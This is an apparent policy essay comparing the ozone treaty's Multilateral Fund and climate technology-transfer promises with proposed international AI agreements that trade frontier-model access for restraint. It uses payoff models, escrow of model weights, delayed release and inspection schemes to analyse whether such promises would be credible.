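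A committee of fourteen runs the Multilateral Fund, which pays the costs. Donors and recipients have seven seats each. If the members can't reach consensus, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. A proposal backed by all seven donors and three recipients would have the ten votes needed for two-thirds, but it would still fail because three is not a majority of the recipients.

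Recipients also have leverage under Article 5. A country that can't meet its deadlines because the money or technology has not arrived can notify the other parties, who must then decide what to do. Until they meet, nobody can start proceedings against the country for breaking the treaty.

The fund began with $160 million for 1991–93, and donors added $80 million to cover India and China when they joined. By 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion, about $150 million a year, and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Recipients had phased out 510,094 tonnes of the chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each destroys. Up to 2014, when nearly all the spending was on ozone, the cost was about $7,000 a tonne.

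### From an application to a converted factory

A company that wants a grant usually works with the World Bank or a UN agency and with its government's ozone office, which the fund also pays for. Together they choose a substitute and estimate the extra costs. The committee then approves or rejects the project.

*Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund* (Seidel and Ye, 2015) describes a project at Fortune Tobacco, a cigarette maker that was the largest single user of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Philippines. The company used a CFC to puff up tobacco leaves so that each cigarette needed less tobacco. It wanted to switch to dry ice, but someone else held the Philippine patent on that process. Free alternatives using steam or nitrogen existed, but the company thought they worked less well. The fund's committee approved the project and agreed to pay the patent's owner 9 to 12 cents a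 pound until the patent ran out. The project ran late, and the patent expired before the new process started up, so the fund never paid any royalties.

Paying for a licence did not guarantee that the technology worked. The fund's guidelines allowed $50,000 per machine to license a German process that made foam with liquid carbon dioxide. Many of the factories had technical trouble with it and used methylene chloride, which is toxic, instead. The committee stopped approving such projects.

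Cuba was closer to the position of an excluded state when it converted its asthma inhalers. American restrictions kept US companies and experts away, and other suppliers quoted far more for a licence than the committee would pay. The fund instead provided $1 million, which Cuba used to hire experts to work with its own industry. Bangladesh and Pakistan later did something similar. An excluded state might likewise get more from money to hire engineers than from a discount on the project's own service.

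The fund favoured cheap, proven methods and avoided paying for upgrades, so that a factory would end up with roughly the level of technology it had before. It did not try to turn recipients into competitors. This suited companies that only used CFCs, but it suited India, China and South Korea less well because they also made CFCs and wanted to make the replacements.

### What Indian and Korean companies did when they could not get a licence

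The main substitute for CFCs in refrigerators was the gas HFC-134a. According to Jha and Hoffmann's study, one supplier quoted an Indian company $25 million for the technology. The study put the highest reasonable fee at $8 million, and industry sources lowered that estimate to $2 million when the price of the gas fell. The supplier also suggested a joint venture in which it would hold the majority, or a limit on Indian exports, but the company rejected both.

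According to Down To Earth's *A case of myopia?*, production was controlled by DuPont of the United States, ICI of Britain and Elf-Atochem of France. Licensing the technology to India would have given these companies a competitor in place of a customer.

Two Indian CFC makers, SRF and Navin Fluorine, paid for part of a research project at a state institute in Hyderabad instead. They got no help from the fund, because donors would pay for domestic research only if the country promised never to ask for money to buy technology in the same field. Under that condition, if the research failed, India would have had neither the technology nor the fund's money to buy it.

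SRF eventually succeeded in making HFC-134a. Refindustry's *SRF Limited Expands its Refrigerants Portfolio to Service the AC Industry* describes it as the only Indian maker, using technology it developed itself. In December 2014, SRF (2014) announced that it had bought DuPont's medical-grade HFC-134a business, including the know-how.

Some other companies avoided the problem. An IPCC case study describes Indian refrigerator makers that switched to hydrocarbons. India's four CFC producers also shared most of an $82 million grant for closing their plants, and Down To Earth reported that they planned to make HCFCs, older and less harmful substitutes that they already produced. China received $150 million for the same purpose and put some of it into an HFC-134a plant. Grants for closing factories could therefore finance capability that the fund was reluctant to pay for directly.

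Technology for fire extinguishers was harder to obtain. Chinese and Russian researchers worked out how to make one substitute for halon, an extinguishing gas, but an American company's patent on the substitute's use would have kept them from selling it. The company would deal with Indian firms only through joint ventures that it controlled.

South Korea got the delay but agreed not to draw on the fund. When it joined in 1992, it used 0.62 kg of the controlled chemicals per person, twice the limit for developing countries. It cut this to 0.29 kg in 1993, and the other parties reclassified it as a developing country in 1994. According to an OECD study, the government taxed CFCs and halons, raising $30 million by the end of 2000, and spent the money on things such as research loans. Korea cut its production and use of these chemicals by 69% between 1992 and 2001. But in 2001 it still imported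 all of its HFC-134a, the most important substitute, and imported a third more of it than in 1997. This suggests that the research had not yet enabled Korea to supply its own HFC-134a.

Sources disagree about how common such trouble was. IGSD's *Cooling India with Less Warming* (2014) argues that patents have not historically hindered production in developing countries, since many expire during the extra years those countries get to comply. Seidel and Ye add that owners never filed patents in most of these countries. They cite a 2007 review that found patents had constrained only two projects, both in India.

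The delay helped less than this suggests. A patent usually lasts twenty years, so one filed in 1985 expired in 2005, in time for a country that had to finish its phase-out by 2010. But some of the HFC-134a patents date from the early 1990s, and one filed in 1992 did not expire until 2012. The two views are still mostly compatible, because countries that only wanted to use the substitutes seldom had trouble with patents, while the few that wanted to make them sometimes did.

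The problem returned with the next generation of refrigerants. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate, so in 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to cut them too. Down To Earth's *A monopoly like none other* counted 107 Indian patents on HFOs, the replacements for HFCs, and concluded that no Indian company could sell HFOs without a licence. Navin Fluorine got a licence from the American company Honeywell in 2016, but Autocar Professional's *Honeywell inks pact with Navin Fluorine* (2016) reports that Navin Fluorine had to produce exclusively for Honeywell. India gained a factory and some skills but no control over the product. The Japanese company Daikin was more generous with a different refrigerant, opening 93 patents to all manufacturers in 2015.

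### The fund in 2026

The Kigali agreement seems to be working. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and that almost all parties have met their first targets. The fund has approved $174.5 million for the first plans of 91 countries.

Donors have nevertheless become less generous. In November 2026 the parties met in Kigali again to set the budget for 2027–29. Their expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). They agreed on $695 million, little more than half of the lowest estimate and below the $965 million for 2024–26. Only $360 million is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier rounds. The budget for 2021–23 had included $475 million of new money, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022).

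The Ozone Secretariat calls the new budget adequate, and the leftover $335 million suggests that the fund was not short of money before. But if the panel is right about how much is needed, recipients will have to delay some work or pay for it themselves. Countries must still renegotiate the funding for this promise, the best known of its kind, every three years.

### The climate promise

Article 4.5 of the UN climate convention commits rich countries to "promote, facilitate and finance, as appropriate" the transfer of climate technology. The words "as appropriate" give them wide discretion over how much to do. Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their own commitments depends on whether rich countries deliver the money and technology they promised.

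The climate convention's provision gave developing countries much less leverage than the similar one in the ozone treaty. The Montreal Protocol required developing countries to cut ozone-depleting substances by set dates, so other countries lost something if they stopped. The climate convention set no such emissions cuts for them, so they had very little they could threaten to suspend.

In 2010 governments set up a Technology Mechanism, made up of a committee that advises on policy and the Climate Technology Centre and Network. The Centre answers requests from developing countries, for instance for a study of which flood-warning system to buy. It has usually had about $10 million a year and can provide up to about $250,000 of help per request, so its whole budget would cover about forty requests of the largest size each year. It gives countries advice but, unlike the ozone fund, does not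 pay to convert their factories.

Most climate money flows through other channels. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide and raise $100 billion a year by 2020. The OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, counted $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022, so the countries met the goal two years late. The combined shortfall for 2020 and 2021 was $27 billion, more than five times what donors had ever pledged to the ozone fund. Roughly 70% of the public money in 2022 was loans, whereas the ozone fund mostly gives grants.

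In 2024 governments set a new climate finance goal of $300 billion a year by 2035. The 2026 climate summit, in Antalya, made less progress. Simon Stiell, who heads the UN's climate secretariat, reports that countries could not agree on the main political text but did agree to strengthen the institutions for technology transfer and to advance a work programme on finance (*Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, 2026).

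Clean technology has spread anyway. According to Stiell, renewables made up more than 85% of the power capacity added worldwide last year, and over 90% of new renewable projects produce electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels. A country that wants solar panels can buy them from many competing manufacturers without relying on Article 4.5.

### Why the ozone promise worked better

There are five common explanations for the difference.

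Having few producers probably made the ozone treaty easier to agree, because it is easier to negotiate with a handful of chemical companies than with every power company, carmaker and farmer. The companies could also profit from a ban on CFCs by selling the substitutes. But the small number of producers probably also made the technology harder to license, since it allowed a supplier to ask for $25 million for its technology.

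The best evidence that cheap substitutes sped up the move away from ozone-depleting chemicals comes from India, where every industry had the same treaty, fund and government. Spray-can makers could buy a propellant for a third to half the price of CFCs, and insecticide makers began switching before India joined the treaty. Foam makers also had cheap, unpatented options and moved quickly. Refrigerator and fire-extinguisher makers, whose substitutes belonged to a few foreign companies, lagged. Thailand's electronics companies, which had alternatives at little extra cost, cut their imports of ozone-depleting solvents by almost 95%. The spread of cheap solar power also supports this explanation.

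Donors could estimate the cost of the ozone treaty because a limited number of factories needed converting, and $150 million a year, divided among all the rich countries, was easy to afford. The new annual climate goal is 58 times the total that donors had pledged to the ozone fund by 2025. Low cost cannot be the whole explanation, though, since donors fell short of the panel's estimate in 2026, when the sums were still small.

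Parties to the Montreal Protocol may not trade the listed chemicals with countries outside it. Jha and Hoffmann's studies find that this ban mattered most to Thailand, which made no CFCs and would have lost its suppliers. Thailand joined in 1989. India, which made its own CFCs, held out until 1992 and joined mainly because it expected money and technology. The rule still had force much later, when the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/16* found South Korea in breach for exporting 55 tonnes of HCFCs to a non-party in 2008 and 2009, and South Korea stopped. The climate convention has no such rule. Trade measures explain only why recipients joined, since they gave nobody a way to punish a donor that did not pay.

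Under the ozone treaty, developing countries' votes over the money gave them some protection against being outvoted, as the theory of credible promises would suggest. How much the voting rules mattered is hard to tell, because the parties have decided almost everything by consensus. When two countries wanted the same committee seat in July 2026, a UNEP meeting record noted that a vote would be the first failure of consensus in the treaty's history. The Green Climate Fund, the largest UN climate fund, also gives developing countries half of its board seats, but it handles only a small part of climate finance, and board seats help only if most of the money goes through the board.

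Cheap substitutes and bounded costs seem to be the main reasons. The leverage that Article 5 gave developing countries probably helped as well, since donors needed those countries to meet their deadlines.

### Which of these conditions an AI project would share

| Condition | Ozone | Climate | Monopoly AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A handful of chemical companies | No; many producers in many industries | One |
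| Cheap substitutes | Yes, in most industries | Increasingly | Older models, which may stop improving |
| Bounded cost | About $150 million a year | No | Only for some forms of sharing |
| Trade measures against outsiders | Yes | No | Likely, and much harsher |
| Recipients' votes over the money | Half the seats | Half the seats in one fund | None, unless a treaty grants them |
| A target that stays put | Mostly | Partly | Only for some tasks |
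| Little military use | Yes | Mostly | No |

A monopoly project would have the first condition in an extreme form, with the same drawback. An Indian company that refused DuPont's terms could ask ICI or do its own research, as SRF did. An excluded state would have no other supplier, and a ban on outside frontier training would prevent it from developing the technology itself. Waiting would also help less, because a patent application has to describe the invention and the patent expires after about twenty years, whereas a project can keep its weights and training methods secret for as long as its security holds.

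The project could easily impose trade measures. Forethought's design, for instance, would cut off AI trade with countries that broke its terms. A state that imports all its AI would then be in Thailand's position, with a strong reason to join, but the trade measures would not make the project keep its own promises.

The biggest difference from AI is that ozone technology only had to do a fixed job. A refrigerator factory that has given up CFCs stays converted. The parties later restricted HCFCs and HFCs too, but they had decades to do it. Frontier models go out of date within months, so a fund that set its budget every three years would have to estimate the cost of models that nobody had built yet.

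Sharing AI also carries different dangers. A government could hardly use CFC-free refrigeration technology against the donor, so donors had mainly commercial reasons to withhold it. An AI donor could also refuse on safety grounds, or use safety as an excuse.

Compliance would also be harder to check under an AI agreement. CFCs and HFCs leak into the air, where scientists can measure them. At the 2026 meeting the parties discussed why the atmosphere contains more of one gas, HFC-23, than countries' reports account for. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so a project that gave other states technology in return for restraint would be less sure that they were complying.

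Some kinds of AI are much more like ozone technology. A model that reads chest scans does a fixed job, has little military use, and costs a predictable amount to install. If the state of fifty million had 500 hospitals and each needed $200,000 of equipment and training, the total would be $100 million, which the project could pay in instalments over several years. A treaty could define this as an agreed incremental cost, give recipients half the seats on the committee that paid it, and let them suspend their own commitments if the money did not arrive. A promise of continuing access to the frontier model would be much harder to write this way, because nobody could say in advance what it would cost or when the project had fulfilled it.

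## Agreements that trade access for restraint

Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries gave up a group of chemicals and got money and substitutes in return. Under an AI agreement, excluded states could give up something more valuable by promising not to build frontier models in exchange for access or other benefits from the monopoly project. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a similar bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and get help with peaceful nuclear technology. But those states can still build their own power stations, whereas a state that stopped developing advanced AI would have no substitute of its own if the project didn't deliver what it had promised.

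### What the proposals ask for

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes the least restraint. The United States and its allies would form a club whose members regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep high-risk systems away from non-members. Members could still build frontier models if they met common safety standards. Poorer members could choose among subsidised access, reserved capacity for running models, help with adapting them, training for their own people, and cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. This threat is serious because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

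Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, added a military threat in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer AI's benefits to every country that supported the coalition. Eventually, its last opponents would be better off giving up the competition in return for the benefits than fighting a stronger enemy. Amodei's 2026 version, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is milder. Members would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, and any country could join if it met standards that include rejecting AI-powered repression. Members would not have to give up frontier development. Both versions would protect the lead of Amodei's own company, among others.

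Dennis and colleagues come closest to describing a direct exchange, in which leading states could promise outsiders a share of the profits and useful technology so that they do not start risky programmes of their own. If outsiders believed the promise, they might gain more by cutting their own AI spending than by entering a race they would probably lose. But if the leading states broke it, the outsiders would be more vulnerable than before. Dennis and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce such a promise, and note that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's foreign-aid target in 2023. The choice of what to share also matters, because in some models of AI competition, sharing technology narrows the gap and can tempt a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

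A government can also pursue this exchange without a treaty. The American think tank CNAS (2025) advised Washington to help other countries get useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier computing power of their own. A state that accepted the applications would not have to promise anything, but it could become as dependent as one that had signed a treaty.

### When giving up a programme pays

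Suppose access to the project's AI is worth 100 units a year to a state. A national programme would cost the state 20 a year and would give it a fallback worth 60, and no free model is good enough to use instead.

| | Year with access | Year without access | Average if the chance of a cutoff is 20% | Average if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State keeps its programme | 80 | 40 | 72 | 60 |
| State drops its programme | 100 | 0 | 80 | 50 |

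If p is the chance of a cutoff in any year, dropping the programme pays when

100(1 − p) > 80(1 − p) + 40p

which is true only if p is below one in three. A single cutoff lasting three years out of nine would be enough to reach that limit.

The value of access doesn't affect whether the state should keep its own programme. The programme costs 20 every year and brings in 60 only during a cutoff, so it is worth keeping if the probability of a cutoff in a given year is more than one third. The project could therefore give the state more reason to close its programme by making the service more reliable, but not by doubling its quality.

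The project could also refuse to supply any state that kept its own programme. Such a state would get 40 every year, so it would do better to sign if the chance of a cutoff was below 60%. Making access conditional could therefore raise the risk of a cutoff that states would accept from one in three to 60%. If the risk was between those two levels, a state would have good reason to sign and then continue its programme in secret.

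A state gives up much less by promising restraint when it can use free models. If the state could download a model worth 50 units, its own programme would add only 10 units during a cutoff and would never repay its cost. Many states are in roughly this position today. If a monopoly stopped free models from improving, more of these states would have something to lose by promising restraint.

### Promises from a provider that is growing stronger

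The chance of a cutoff may also rise once the state has signed. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why states sometimes fail to agree even when neither is hiding anything. Because war is destructive, some settlement always exists that both sides prefer to fighting. But nobody can force a state to keep to the settlement, and a side that is growing stronger will later want better terms. If power is shifting far and fast enough, the side losing power will fight while it is still strong. Powell finds the same mechanism in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of why elites extended the vote.

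Excluded states are strongest early on, when they could still build a rival to the project. Suppose there are 100 units a year to divide for ten years. If the excluded states build a rival now, they and the project each get 40 a year, and the rivalry wastes 20. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the states 45 and the project 55. But if the project could take 90 a year after the first year whatever the states did, it could credibly promise them only 10 a year from then on. Even if it gave them everything in the first year, they would receive 100 + 9 × 10 = 190 units, compared with 400 from building a rival. They would therefore build the rival, and both sides would be worse off than under the deal.

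Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the rising side's power grows by more than the two sides save by avoiding conflict. In this example, the project could secure 400 units if the rivalry began now and 810 if it began a year later. That increase of 410 exceeds the 200 units a deal would save. The states could accept a deal if the project could later take no more than about two-thirds of each year's total. Real states might settle for less, because building a rival model secures a share of the gains less firmly than winning a war does.

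A national AI programme also gives a state bargaining power, so a state that gives it up will be in a weaker position when the project makes its next demand. Powell compares Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, where the disputed land had military value. The political scientist James Fearon found that a series of small concessions need not lead to war, because the stronger side keeps asking for slightly more but never so much that the other would rather fight. War can follow if one concession sharply changes the odds of winning, as the loss of a mountain pass might. For an AI programme, the equivalent might be losing the last team that knows how to train a large model. By Powell's formula, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the odds have to move by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

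*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a harsher case, in which the United States tries to convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the difficulties it identifies also apply to promises of access. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a government that AI has made much richer, and the government that makes a promise may not be the one that has to keep it. For example, the now-abandoned AI Diffusion Rule was one of the Biden administration's last acts and sorted countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A state that had closed its AI programme in return for a place in the top group would have lost that place within four months.

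Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are unsure how powerful the leader will become. A promise then has to last only until the balance of power changes again.

A halt that also bound the leader would remove much of the problem, because the project would stop pulling ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes keeping such restrictions until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. But most proposed limits are expected to end eventually, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes. The leader could then restart with its chips and staff, while a state that had dismantled its programme would have to rebuild it.

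### Escrow, delays, chips and instalments

A state can give up its programme more safely if it would still have something to use after a cutoff. In the earlier example, if another arrangement gave the state a fallback worth 30, it would gain from dropping its programme as long as the chance of a cutoff was below two in three. With a fallback worth 40, it would do at least as well without the programme whatever the chance of a cutoff, because the programme is worth only 40 after costs.

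The project could place its weights in escrow with a neutral agent, who would give them to the state if a specified event occurred, such as thirty days without service. Patell and Guest count escrow among their more speculative mechanisms. The project could defeat the arrangement by depositing a damaged or outdated file, so the state's experts would have to test the deposit on the agent's machines. The project could also slow the service without stopping it, so the agreement would have to specify speed and quality. The agent's government could forbid the release, which is a reason to divide the decryption key among agents in several countries.

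The hardest question is what to do about a state that cheats. If expelling a state triggered the release of the weights, a state could break the rules to get them. If it did not, the project could avoid releasing them by calling every cutoff an expulsion. Somebody independent of both would have to decide whether the state had broken the rules.

Until the weights are released, escrow adds only a few more places for thieves to attack. But if the project cut off twenty states in one crisis, all of them would receive copies. If each holder carried a 1% yearly chance of disaster, the combined yearly chance would rise from 1% to about 19%. Sealed weights would reduce that danger.

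The project could instead hand over every model after a fixed delay, whether or not there had been a dispute. If each yearly version is worth 20 units more than the last, a three-year-old model is worth 40 and a two-year-old model is worth 60, as much as the national programme's, and neither costs the state anything to develop. The project could still withhold a model by missing the deadline or declaring the model too dangerous to release. Withholding it would be harder if an escrow agent already held the file and had orders to release it on time unless a large majority of members objected.

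Delayed release carries more proliferation risk than escrow. If escrow had a 5% chance of being triggered each year, there would be a 60% chance of no release in ten years, whereas a fixed delay guarantees release. The delay would therefore have to be long enough for defences to catch up.

Chips located in the state would give it some time after a cutoff, even if the supplier refused to replace them. But if the chips contained a remote lock, the supplier could disable them at once. O'Keefe tentatively suggests that hardware mechanisms could stop exported chips from being used for certain risky purposes. A state would want proof that the same mechanism could not disable chips its hospitals depend on. The state would also need a model to run on the chips, so this arrangement would work best alongside escrow or delayed release.

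The project worries that the state could use the chips to restart its programme. O'Keefe warns more generally that a state might leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had received. Nearly anything that protects a state if the project breaks its promises also makes it easier for the state to break its own.

Exchanging in instalments would limit what either side could gain by cheating. If the state closed a quarter of its programme each year in return for a transfer of equal value, and the project broke its promise in the first year, the state would lose about 15 units of fallback instead of 60. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* likewise proposes to start with transparency and confidence-building, as arms control has usually done. The proliferation risk is low if the project transfers medicines or money, and rises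 once the instalments include weights.

Small steps help prevent a breakdown, but they may not protect the weaker side. In Fearon's model, that side ends up no better off than if it had fought. A programme is also hard to divide, since a quarter of a training team may not be able to train anything useful. Once the state has closed the last quarter, it has nothing left to withhold. It might do better to keep a small team permanently so that it could rebuild faster. This would cost 5 units a year if costs fell in proportion to team size.

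### Checking both sides

A state might take the project's benefits and keep building its own AI in secret. An undetected programme would give it the same returns as an open one. The agreement could cut off the state's access for the year if inspectors find the programme.

| Chance of a cutoff | Average for an honest state | Average for a state that cheats and is never caught | Yearly chance of detection that makes honesty pay |
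|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 72 | None needed |
| 40% | 60 | 64 | Above 17% |
| 50% | 50 | 60 | Above 50% |

A reliable provider would need few inspectors because its customers would have little reason to cheat, while an unreliable one would need to catch most cheating and might never be able to.

O'Keefe suggests expert inspections, reviews by other members, and the intelligence services of powerful states. He says nobody knows whether this would work at an acceptable cost, and notes that nuclear inspection took decades to develop. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China begin by telling each other where their large data centres are and what their unreleased systems can do. Excluded states could make similar declarations, though they could leave out a small hidden site more easily than a large one.

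Inspectors would also have less time as computing power grew. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that a pause between the United States and China holds only while each side has time to answer a secret advance by the other. Suppose a secret training run takes 24 months, and the other side needs nine months to discover it and respond. If the cheating side's hidden computing power doubles every year, the same run would take 12 months if started a year later, and six months if started two years later. The cheating side could then finish before the other side responded, even though its models were no better at the start.

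An excluded state would find it harder to catch up with a project that was still advancing. But it could be dangerous without catching up, since a model some way behind the frontier might still help someone make a pathogen.

Inspection could also become a permanent expense. In December 1953 President Eisenhower launched "Atoms for Peace", which offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. In a letter that year, quoted by Powell, he worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might oblige the United States to consider starting a war at the best moment. A project that had to monitor dozens of states indefinitely might likewise look for a cheaper option, such as denying all of them chips.

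The excluded states would also need to inspect the project to check whether it was giving them the version it had promised, whether the file in escrow was genuine, and whether it was preparing to stop relying on them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a stronger safeguard, in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. A state that lost its access could then stop the project. The project would have little reason to give a key to a state of fifty million people unless it feared what that state might build, and that fear would end once the state closed its own programme. The state should therefore have the key, the escrow deposit and the chips in place before it dismisses its engineers.
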